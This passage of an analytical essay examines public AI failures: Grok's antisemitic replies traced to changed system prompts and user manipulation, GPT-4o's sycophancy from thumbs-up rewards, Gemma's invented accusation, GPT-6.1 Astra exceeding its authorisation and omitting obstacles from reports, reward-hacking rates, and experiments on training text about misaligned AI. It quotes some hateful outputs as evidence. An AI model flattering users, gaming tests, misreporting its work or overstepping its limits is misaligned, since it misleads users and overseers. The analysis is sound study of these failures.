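The refusals are the critics' best evidence, because Gemini applied a rule against specifying race to requests for white people but not to requests for Black people. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, confirmed that the variety was deliberate. He wrote that Google designed its pictures to reflect its global users as part of its AI principles, and would continue to do so for open-ended requests. Critics also cited a text answer from Gemini that it was hard to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Rewriting image prompts cannot explain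 that answer, so it suggests a wider problem. Excessive caution about politics and left-wing bias would explain it equally well.

The two explanations are compatible. Google openly chose to show a range of people by default, which is a choice about values. Failing to exempt the German army of 1943 was an engineering mistake that this choice did not require. A shared outlook may have influenced which mistakes the staff looked for, since a team worried about all-white pictures will test for those first and may never ask for a white family. This is a guess, because Google did not publish its test prompts. The images Robertson reported of white founders and white-looking American women count against the strongest political claim, that Google had set out to remove white people altogether.

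In a memo to staff that NPR reviewed, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", but he did not concede that there was a motive behind them. His remedies were mostly procedural, including better launch processes and more adversarial testing.

### The return of the feature

Hassabis said on 26 February that Google planned to restore images of people within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Six months later, on 28 August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would generate images of people again using a new model, Imagen 3, starting with an early version in English for paying subscribers. Google ruled out realistic pictures of identifiable individuals, all depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.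 It mentioned technical improvements, better test sets and adversarial testing, but did not say whether the chatbot still added ethnicities to prompts.

Later tests suggest that the original skew survived. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that Google's Imagen tended to draw white people when asked for chief executives, software engineers and teachers. Instructions to diversify changed its pictures strongly, while xAI's Grok-2 often overcorrected and drew few or no white people in several occupations. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested newer models from Google and OpenAI and reports that requests that didn't mention race still mostly produced light-skinned, white people. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women made up 1 to 18 per cent of the scientists that recent models drew, compared with 48 per cent of scientists in American labour statistics.

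## Grok, May and July 2025: changed instructions and what the model brought to them

Google never published the instructions that probably led Gemini to draw a German soldier of 1943 as Black. xAI disclosed more about its chatbot Grok, which failed publicly twice in 2025. In May, Grok brought up a supposed genocide of white South Africans in replies about other subjects, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI blamed changed instructions both times and listed the ones it blamed for the July failure. There is fairly good evidence that these changes triggered the failures. But instructions can only make a model more likely to write what its training has made it able to write, so Grok's training may have contributed too.

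People can use Grok privately in an app, and businesses can run the model through a programming interface, or API. On the social network X, which Musk also owns, anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. These services can have different system prompts, and both failures occurred in the public replies.

### South Africa in unrelated replies, May 2025

In May 2025, X users who asked Grok about a variety of subjects received false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans, as *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* recounts. Grok behaved normally again the next day. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to change the system prompt, but it did not disclose the employee's name or the text of the change. The company called the change "an unauthorized modification," according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

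According to Grok's replies to users, its prompt required it to accept the genocide as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". This wording fits Grok's behavior, but Grok may have made it up.

The pattern of the replies is better evidence. A model that had picked up this conspiracy theory from its training text would repeat it mainly in conversations about South Africa, race or crime, and would not start raising it everywhere one day and stop the next. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* that making a language model spread one person's ideology quickly is hard, but that a company could try to force it by changing the system prompt.

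xAI blamed the same change for a later reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". This is less convincing, since an instruction about South Africa has no obvious bearing on the Holocaust. Grok's ordinary prompt could explain the reply at least as well. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that it told the chatbot to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

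An xAI engineer had also changed Grok's instructions in February, telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May failure, xAI promised stricter review and constant monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can use these prompts to check part of the company's account of what happened in July.

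### The days before the July update

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) reports that Musk had said xAI would retrain the chatbot because it had learned from "far too much garbage", and had asked users of X to contribute "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

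The main events of July followed in this order, with the times of day in Pacific time:

| July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI tells Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims; the press reports its replies about "Jewish executives" |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | An update adds retired instructions to @grok |
| 8 July, morning | xAI's staff notice bad replies |
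| 8 July, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables @grok |
| 8 July, night | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
| 9 July | Musk calls Grok "too compliant"; xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI publishes its explanation |

The replies about Jewish executives began with a viral post saying that films are almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". The blogger thezvi reproduces the exchange in *No, Grok, No*. A user asked Grok what one would know, and Grok cited anti-white stereotypes and "forced diversity" in Hollywood. Another user asked whether a particular group was responsible. Grok said yes and named Jewish executives. In June, according to eWeek, it had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic.

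Ha's article appeared on 6 July, so the update of 7 July cannot have caused these replies. The instruction about politically incorrect claims may have caused them. NPR dates it to Sunday 6 July, but the programmer Lucas Hansen, cited in Fortune (2025), dated it to Monday 7 July, which would be too late. One user noticed that the published prompts had not changed when Grok's partisan answers appeared, and suspected that the software that finds sources for Grok was the cause. However, xAI updated the published copy by hand, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, so it may have lagged behind the real prompt.

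The other possibility is that xAI had already retrained the model as Musk had promised, but nobody outside the company knows whether it had. xAI's later explanation covers only the sixteen hours after the update, so it does not account for why Grok had begun to repeat an antisemitic theory before then.

### The retired instructions

xAI traced the praise of Hitler to code "upstream" of @grok, meaning code that prepares a request before the model receives it. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, which are old ones that the company no longer meant to use. Some were harmless, such as a rule against including links. Others told Grok to be "maximally based", slang for stating unpopular opinions without apology, and to mention any news related to the post.

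xAI's staff looked for the lines responsible through what they called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system and checks what changes, so it applies the test for causes to single lines of a prompt. xAI published no figures, but it named three lines:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not worry about giving offence to the politically correct.
- Grok should work out a post's tone, context and language and match them in its reply.
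- Grok should reply like a human, be engaging, and not repeat information from the original post.

When someone tags @grok in a discussion, the model's input includes earlier posts in the thread. xAI wrote that the line about tone made Grok prioritize matching those posts, "including any unsavory posts", over answering responsibly or refusing. In an antisemitic thread, following this line meant adopting an antisemitic tone. The line about political correctness discouraged cautious answers, and the line about repetition probably pushed Grok to add something new to the thread.

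The best-known exchange followed the deadly floods in Texas that month. Grok said a woman in a screenshot was the owner of an X account with the surname Steinberg, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok, dated 2021, and the X account seemed to have nothing to do with her. Grok wrote of the surname, "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what it meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. A user then asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question."

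xAI wrote that the instructions made Grok reinforce any leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. Each hateful reply then added to the hate speech that Grok's next reply would match. Before xAI published its account, thezvi had described a similar process, in which a model that has written something extreme predicts what the kind of writer who produces such things would write next.

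Grok apparently first used the name "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game Wolfenstein, in response to a trick question. thezvi's comments indicate that a user had made Grok choose between that name and a mocking name for a Jew. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, but he also thought no other chatbot would have fallen for the trick.

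### How well xAI's account of July fits the evidence

The Hitler replies that made the news appeared on 8 July, within the sixteen-hour period xAI gave. The company also wrote that no other service using a Grok model was affected, and thezvi had seen reports of strange behaviour only from the public account, not from private Grok. If the public account and private Grok used the same model, the difference in their behaviour must have come from their instructions or the posts they received. Comparing them would then be close to an experiment, but nobody outside xAI could confirm that the models were identical.

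The end of the failure is limited evidence that the retired instructions caused it. The replies stopped because xAI disabled @grok altogether, which would have ended them whatever their cause. They did not return when the bot came back a few days later without those instructions, but by then xAI had made other changes that could have kept them from returning: it had revised the published prompt and announced measures to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

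Outsiders can check parts of the list of retired instructions. The lines about being skeptical and not deferring to the mainstream media match the prompt that xAI published in May, so at least some of the instructions were old. But Willison found that the sentence about offending the politically correct, one of the three that xAI blamed, did not appear in the history of the published prompts. Grok may have used it before xAI began publishing prompts, or the company may have left it out of the published versions.

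Many news reports blamed a different instruction, which told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Blaming it was reasonable at first, because the public could see no other relevant change. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* cites a report that xAI removed this line on the night of 8 July, which made the instruction look like the cause.

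Later events suggest that this line alone could not have produced the Hitler replies. xAI soon used it again. Willison found it in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July, and within days @grok was also allowed to make politically incorrect claims again, but no similar wave of praise for Hitler seems to have followed. The line may still have contributed on 8 July, because it was in force alongside the retired instructions. xAI did not say whether it had tested Grok without the line.

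### What users contributed

Musk first blamed manipulation by users, saying on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be ...". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok into "saying crazy things". The later explanation agrees with xAI's account. The earlier one puts some of the fault in the model, because a tendency to please users usually comes from post-training.

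Users contributed to Grok's offensive replies. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust" and that others got it to write violent rape stories. Users can also hide instructions to Grok in their posts, as thezvi warns, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply. Users chose the subject and often the slant, but Grok composed the text. They didn't have to dictate the sentences, as users of Tay's repeat function had done.

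Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without being asked. Hostile posts also cannot explain the timing, because users had been trying to provoke Grok before 7 July. Many of the replies probably required both the hostile posts and the retired instructions, but only the instructions were new.

### Whether the fault was independent of the model

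xAI wrote that the root cause was the update to the upstream code and that this was "independent of the underlying language model". In a narrow sense, the claim means that xAI did not change the model on the night of 7 July. The timing and the unaffected private service support this. In a broader sense, it would mean that the model had nothing to do with the failure, and xAI's evidence cannot establish that. In its ablations the company changed the instructions, apparently without changing the model. Such tests can identify the harmful lines but cannot show how another model would have responded to them.

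A language model can follow an instruction to match an antisemitic thread only if it has learned how antisemites write. Grok could copy some of the hatred from the posts it was given, but its remark about the surname Steinberg also required some association between surnames, Jews and a far-right catchphrase. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, argued in Morrow and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, that a model must have trained on conspiracy theories to talk about them, and suggested forums such as 4chan as a possible source.

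Such text is not hard to find in training data. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist speech in the training data of language models, reproduces samples in which writers accuse Jews of brainwashing white people. In others, writers complain about films that cast Black actors as historically white heroes, a theme close to Grok's in the exchange about Hollywood. Grok's own training data remain largely unknown, but Alex Mahadevan, a journalist and AI specialist, said in PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X* that they included posts from X.

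Pretraining text therefore almost certainly helped make the replies possible. But other companies also train their models on large amounts of web text, so the presence of hateful passages alone does not explain why Grok failed and other chatbots did not. Jesse Glass, a researcher at Decide AI, said in the CNN report that Grok appeared to have trained "disproportionately" on such material. Neither he nor Riedl had direct knowledge of xAI's methods. Disproportionate training would explain the replies, but so would an ordinary amount of hateful text combined with an instruction to imitate it.

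Post-training could explain the difference between Grok and its rivals. Developers use it to make a model refuse hateful requests even when a user or system prompt encourages it to comply. xAI wrote that the retired lines had led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". If so, xAI's post-training was too weak to stop three sentences of instructions from overriding those values. Internal documents reviewed by Business Insider show that xAI told the workers who labelled its training examples to mark "woke ideology" and avoid "social phobias" such as racism and antisemitism. Their ratings could have affected how readily Grok went along with a hateful thread, but nobody has measured this.

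Some observers thought the prompt alone could not have caused the July replies. One of them, thezvi, was "very confident" that adding the line about politically incorrect claims to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing similar. He thought it more likely that xAI had fine-tuned Grok, perhaps on narrow material whose effects had spread to other subjects. He did not report testing this prediction, and he wrote before xAI disclosed the retired lines, which went far beyond political incorrectness. His prediction and xAI's account could therefore both be correct.

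xAI's first public statement gives the fine-tuning theory a little support. On 8 July, before the investigation was complete, the company wrote that reports from users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved". This may have been a stock phrase. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thought that a poorly phrased prompt and new training data had probably both contributed, and suggested that Grok was also trying to resemble Musk. This last idea is speculative for the Hitler replies, but it has better support in Grok 4's behaviour a few days later.

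Riedl's description of system prompts may explain why opinions differed so much. He said that added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes push a model "over a tipping point". If he is right, a sentence that does nothing to ChatGPT could greatly change Grok's behaviour, because the instruction's effect would depend on how close training had already brought the model to that point.

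### Tests of old prompts on Grok

The New York Times came closest to running an independent experiment. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper's reporters used the API to give Grok the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

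The changes could be specific to one question. With the 16 May prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. Its answer about gender changed later. The 8 July version described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", but on 11 July Grok called that idea "subjective fluff".

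Instructions meant to push Grok to the right did not shift all its views in that direction. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder makes the weaker claim that Grok "still leaned left" on these topics. Training seems the most likely reason, since it shapes the opinions that a prompt then has to counteract.

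The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. A later study by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia compared Grok 4 with other leading models on controversial topics and found that their views were similar, according to PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*. These findings count against the idea that xAI had trained Grok to hold far-right opinions in all circumstances.

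None of this tests the Hitler replies. A model can give moderate answers to survey questions and still write like a neo-Nazi when instructed to match a neo-Nazi's tone. The Times also tested a sequence of prompts, not the retired instructions in a hostile thread on X. No one seems to have published an experiment that ran the July instructions on another company's model, or on Grok through its API with the original threads.

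Such an experiment would be feasible because xAI published the retired lines and many of the threads survive in screenshots. A researcher could give several models the same threads, with and without the lines, and count the hateful replies. If every model praised Hitler under the July instructions, Grok's post-training would not have been unusually weak. If only Grok did, something about the model would have been an important part of the cause. The exact model that @grok used in July would be harder to obtain, and the screenshots may omit posts that the model received.

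### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Grok 4 soon showed a fault that no instruction explained. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Before answering "Israel", Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. Its displayed reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence".

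Willison had reproduced another user's finding at his first attempt, and he knew of two other cases. But chance affects each run, and a different user who asked the same question saw Grok 4 search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". The response also changed with the wording. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok 4 made three web searches and two searches of X and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

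The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. Willison found no secret instruction to follow Musk. Grok 4 readily displayed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk's opinions. He guessed that the model had inferred the connection from information it already had, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

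xAI confirmed most of this guess on 15 July. It wrote that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. Two days earlier, xAI had noted in a published prompt that this was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company thus located the fault in the model less than a week after it had described the Hitler replies as independent of the model. Its readiness to do so makes the earlier claim slightly more credible, because it did not blame the instructions every time.

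Grok 4 also answered "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the meme about that name. Grok had used the name the week before because it was matching the tone of provocative posts, whereas Grok 4 was repeating publicity about that earlier failure. The second mistake did not require prejudice in the training data, because treating search results as facts about itself was enough to produce it.

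xAI temporarily addressed both faults with new instructions. Willison (2025) records that one required Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another barred it from searching the web or X when users asked about its identity or preferences. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get it to search.

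The company also revised the general prompt after the Hitler replies. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, Grok could now ignore a user's demand that a political answer take a particular format. This instruction would help with questions about Israel that demand a one-word answer, and perhaps with forced choices between offensive names. It does not change the model's underlying tendency, which could reappear if another update removed the instruction.

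In November 2025, users found that Grok praised Musk extravagantly and rated him above the basketball player LeBron James for all-round fitness. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", as he had blamed manipulation in July. He did not mention a changed instruction, so outsiders had no specific wording to retest. The scandal that began in December, over sexualised edits of people's photographs, concerned what Grok would do for its users rather than prejudice in its replies. No independent audit of the July failure seems to have appeared, so xAI's unpublished ablations remain the main evidence for which sentences in the instructions caused it.

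## Withdrawals since 2025 over flattery, false claims and deception

xAI could delete the instructions it blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler and leave the model as it was. OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, because new training had changed the weights of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it flatter its users. The company went back to an older version. That autumn Google removed its model Gemma from a public website after Gemma had invented a criminal accusation against a senator. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had misreported its own actions in tests.

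Only the senator alleged political bias, and she offered little evidence that it caused the false answer. The explanation that models inherit bias from their training data fits GPT-4o better, because it was probably trained on ratings from people who preferred answers that agreed with them.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which a model can gain by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge its answers.

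The change came from post-training, during which OpenAI scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

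An invented calculation shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose that the developer also adds another signal, which happens to give the same scores as the thumbs signal, and that the total is a weighted average:

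| Signals in use | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Primary 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours the frank reply when either new signal is added alone, but it favours flattery when both are added. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It also mentioned changes involving users' stored memories and fresher data, but did not say whether these included new reward signals.

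OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it but missed the fault. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial was a poor check because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up feedback that OpenAI had added to the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well on that measure. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response.

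On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It reports that the restored version gave more balanced answers. This is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but not that the thumbs signal did. To test that, OpenAI would have to train several copies of the model, each leaving out a different change, and it has published no such test. It called its explanation an "early assessment". In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is compatible with the later explanation but less specific.

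If OpenAI is right about the thumbs signal, GPT-4o learned to flatter from user ratings collected after earlier versions were in use. Those ratings reflected a human failing, since people like to be told they are right, but not a prejudice against any group. Removing bigoted passages from the pretraining text would not have helped. The fault was closer to label bias, because OpenAI used a thumbs-up as a measure of a good answer, much as the hospital algorithm used medical costs as a measure of health need.

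The phrase "in check" also implies that GPT-4o had some tendency to flatter before April. OpenAI did not explain where that tendency came from. The update triggered the problem, and the older tendency probably made it possible.

### Gemma and the accusation of political bias

Gemma is a family of Google language models meant for developers. Anyone can download its weights, and until late 2025 people could also use it in AI Studio, a Google website for trying out models. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, raised a false criminal accusation that Gemma had generated against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Google's representative, Markham Erickson, answered that the company was working to reduce such "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a model makes up. He did not know the examples, according to the exchange published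 by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025).

The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Sundar Pichai about a false answer Gemma had given about her. Asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. No such accusation or trooper existed, and the campaign took place in 1998. The links Gemma gave to news articles led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn saw a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives, "whether intentional or the result of ideologically biased training data". She asked Google whether the answer came from training data, fine-tuning or the way the model was run.

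Google took Gemma out of AI Studio but kept it available to developers through its API. Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that Google said it did this because non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use the company had not intended. That does not explain the false answer. According to Blackburn's summary of Google's reply to her, the company said that all large language models hallucinate.

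The details of Gemma's answer fit ordinary fabrication well. A model that predicts likely words can answer a question about an accusation by supplying an accuser, a year and sources, just as Galactica credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. If Gemma had repeated a slander from its training data, the original should exist somewhere, but Blackburn said there were no such news stories.

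Political bias could still have played a part if Gemma produces false criminal accusations against conservatives more readily than against other people. Blackburn's two examples can't establish this because both concern conservatives, and her October letter doesn't include Gemma's answers to the same question about Democrats.

A researcher could test her claim by asking Gemma the same question about every senator, changing only the name. The researcher would need to repeat each question many times and check every accusation against the public record. Asking a neutral question, such as "Who is this senator?", would also help. If Gemma invented crimes only when the question mentioned a crime, the wording would be an important part of the explanation. Outsiders can run this test more easily than most of the tests the earlier cases called for, since Gemma's weights are public.

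The comparison would have to allow for fame. A model has probably read less about obscure politicians and may therefore invent more about them. Suppose that it makes a false accusation in 2 per cent of answers about well-known politicians and 12 per cent of answers about little-known ones, whatever their party. These two invented lists would then give different results:

| | Well-known | Little-known | Answers with a false accusation |
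|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Republicans | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| 100 Democrats | 60 | 40 | 6% |

The Republicans do worse here even though the model takes no account of party. A fair test would compare politicians who are about equally well known. Any remaining gap would be evidence of political bias, but the cause could be human ratings or fine-tuning rather than biased training text. Comparing Gemma before and after post-training would help locate the cause.

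Blackburn later made a separate and better argument, that Gemma's false answer was avoidable and Google had released the model without safeguards it already knew how to build. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) reports that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when given the same question. One question is a small test, and Gemini may have done better for other reasons, such as being a larger model. Still, the comparison weakens Google's defence that all such models hallucinate.

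It also weakens the charge of political bias. If hostility to conservatives at Google had shaped the answer, the company's flagship product would probably show it too. A weaker model with fewer safeguards is a simpler explanation for the difference.

Blackburn also pointed out that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications, so Google's withdrawal removed one way to access the model, but the model stayed in use.

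### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was supposed to handle complex tasks with little human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. "Deceptive" here covers cases in which the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, whether or not it planned to mislead anyone.

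In the tests, GPT-6.1 Astra also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. For example, a user might ask such a system to repair one program, and it might also change the settings of a second program but mention only the repair, which would both exceed its authorisation and mislead the user.

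Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling users about its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but does not name them or give the scores, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was. The reason for the withdrawal is still well supported, because a company has little to gain from inventing a fault that delays its own product.

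OpenAI did not name a cause in the training and said only that it would investigate. Jain gave one clue, saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but that OpenAI found it hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits.

Training that rewards finished tasks could produce both faults. A model would score higher if it got past an obstacle by doing something the user had not allowed, unless the scoring penalised that. If the scoring relied on the model's own report, leaving out a problem could also raise the score. The reward would then have measured something slightly different from what the company wanted, as OpenAI suspected had happened with GPT-4o. This is a guess that the public evidence doesn't confirm.

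Human text is a less likely explanation for the decline. Training on stories about people who exceed their orders and cover up mistakes may help make deceptive reports possible, but GPT-6 Astra was presumably trained on such stories too, and it did better on the tests. Something else must have changed, unless OpenAI had greatly altered the mix of training text.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after pausing it because of security incidents, and had cut off their internet access. Removing internet access limits what a model can do outside its task during training, but it does not remove the model's tendency to attempt such actions.

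The reporting problem persisted in the new models. Their system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates them similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI was still investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Because the system card compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, it does not establish how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the model that OpenAI had shelved.

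GPT-6.2 Astra did better in independent tests of a related behaviour. The start-up Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives GPT-6.2 Astra the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This result does not contradict the system card, because a model can do a task honestly and still leave a serious obstacle out of its report.

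## Experiments on whether training text passes on prejudice and competitiveness

Stories about people who hide their mistakes may have helped make GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports possible, but only OpenAI could retrain that model without such stories to find out. Researchers can run this kind of test on smaller models. Some change the training text and retrain the model, while others compare a model before and after post-training.

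These experiments show that pretraining text can pass on a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, though post-training often weakens it. The evidence on prejudice is more mixed. In simulated hiring, most recent language models slightly favour Black candidates or treat the races alike, whereas human employers have tended to favour white candidates. There is little evidence that models learn competitiveness from human text.

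### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The main comparison had four versions:

- The first trained on ordinary web text.
- The second trained on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the data.
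- The third trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The fourth trained on the ordinary text plus the same amount of invented documents about AI systems that behave well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was "misaligned", meaning contrary to what an AI's developers intend. In one, an AI designing its successor can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers used the other 1,503, which had no matching documents, to test whether any effect spread beyond what the documents described.

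All four versions then went through the same post-training, which included about two million example conversations. The table gives the share of questions on which each version chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining text | Matching questions, before post-training | Other questions, before | Matching questions, after | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
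| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and the effect was just as clear on questions that no document had covered. This is experimental evidence, the highest grade, that pretraining text can shape a model's choices.

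The documents about badly behaved AI had little effect when they were included throughout pretraining. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on the matching questions and did not raise it on the others. Even the small rise is hard to interpret, because both scores are close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The researchers presented every question in both orders and averaged the results, which pulls such a model's score towards 50 per cent.

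Tice and colleagues got a clearer result when they trained the finished ordinary model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about badly behaved AI. The model then chose the misaligned action on 74 per cent of the matching questions and 68 per cent of the others, far more often than it would have by guessing. Training on such documents can therefore make a model choose misaligned actions, at least when it happens late in training.

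Post-training reduced these effects but did not remove them. The version with late bad examples was 29 percentage points worse than the ordinary model on the matching questions before post-training and 11 points worse afterwards, a reduction of about three-fifths. The advantage of the model with good examples fell by about two-fifths, from 36 points to 22.

After post-training, the model that had been shown examples of bad behaviour throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. If models simply inherited the behaviour in their training text, the first model would have done worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, removing every bad example from the pretraining text could make a model harder to correct.

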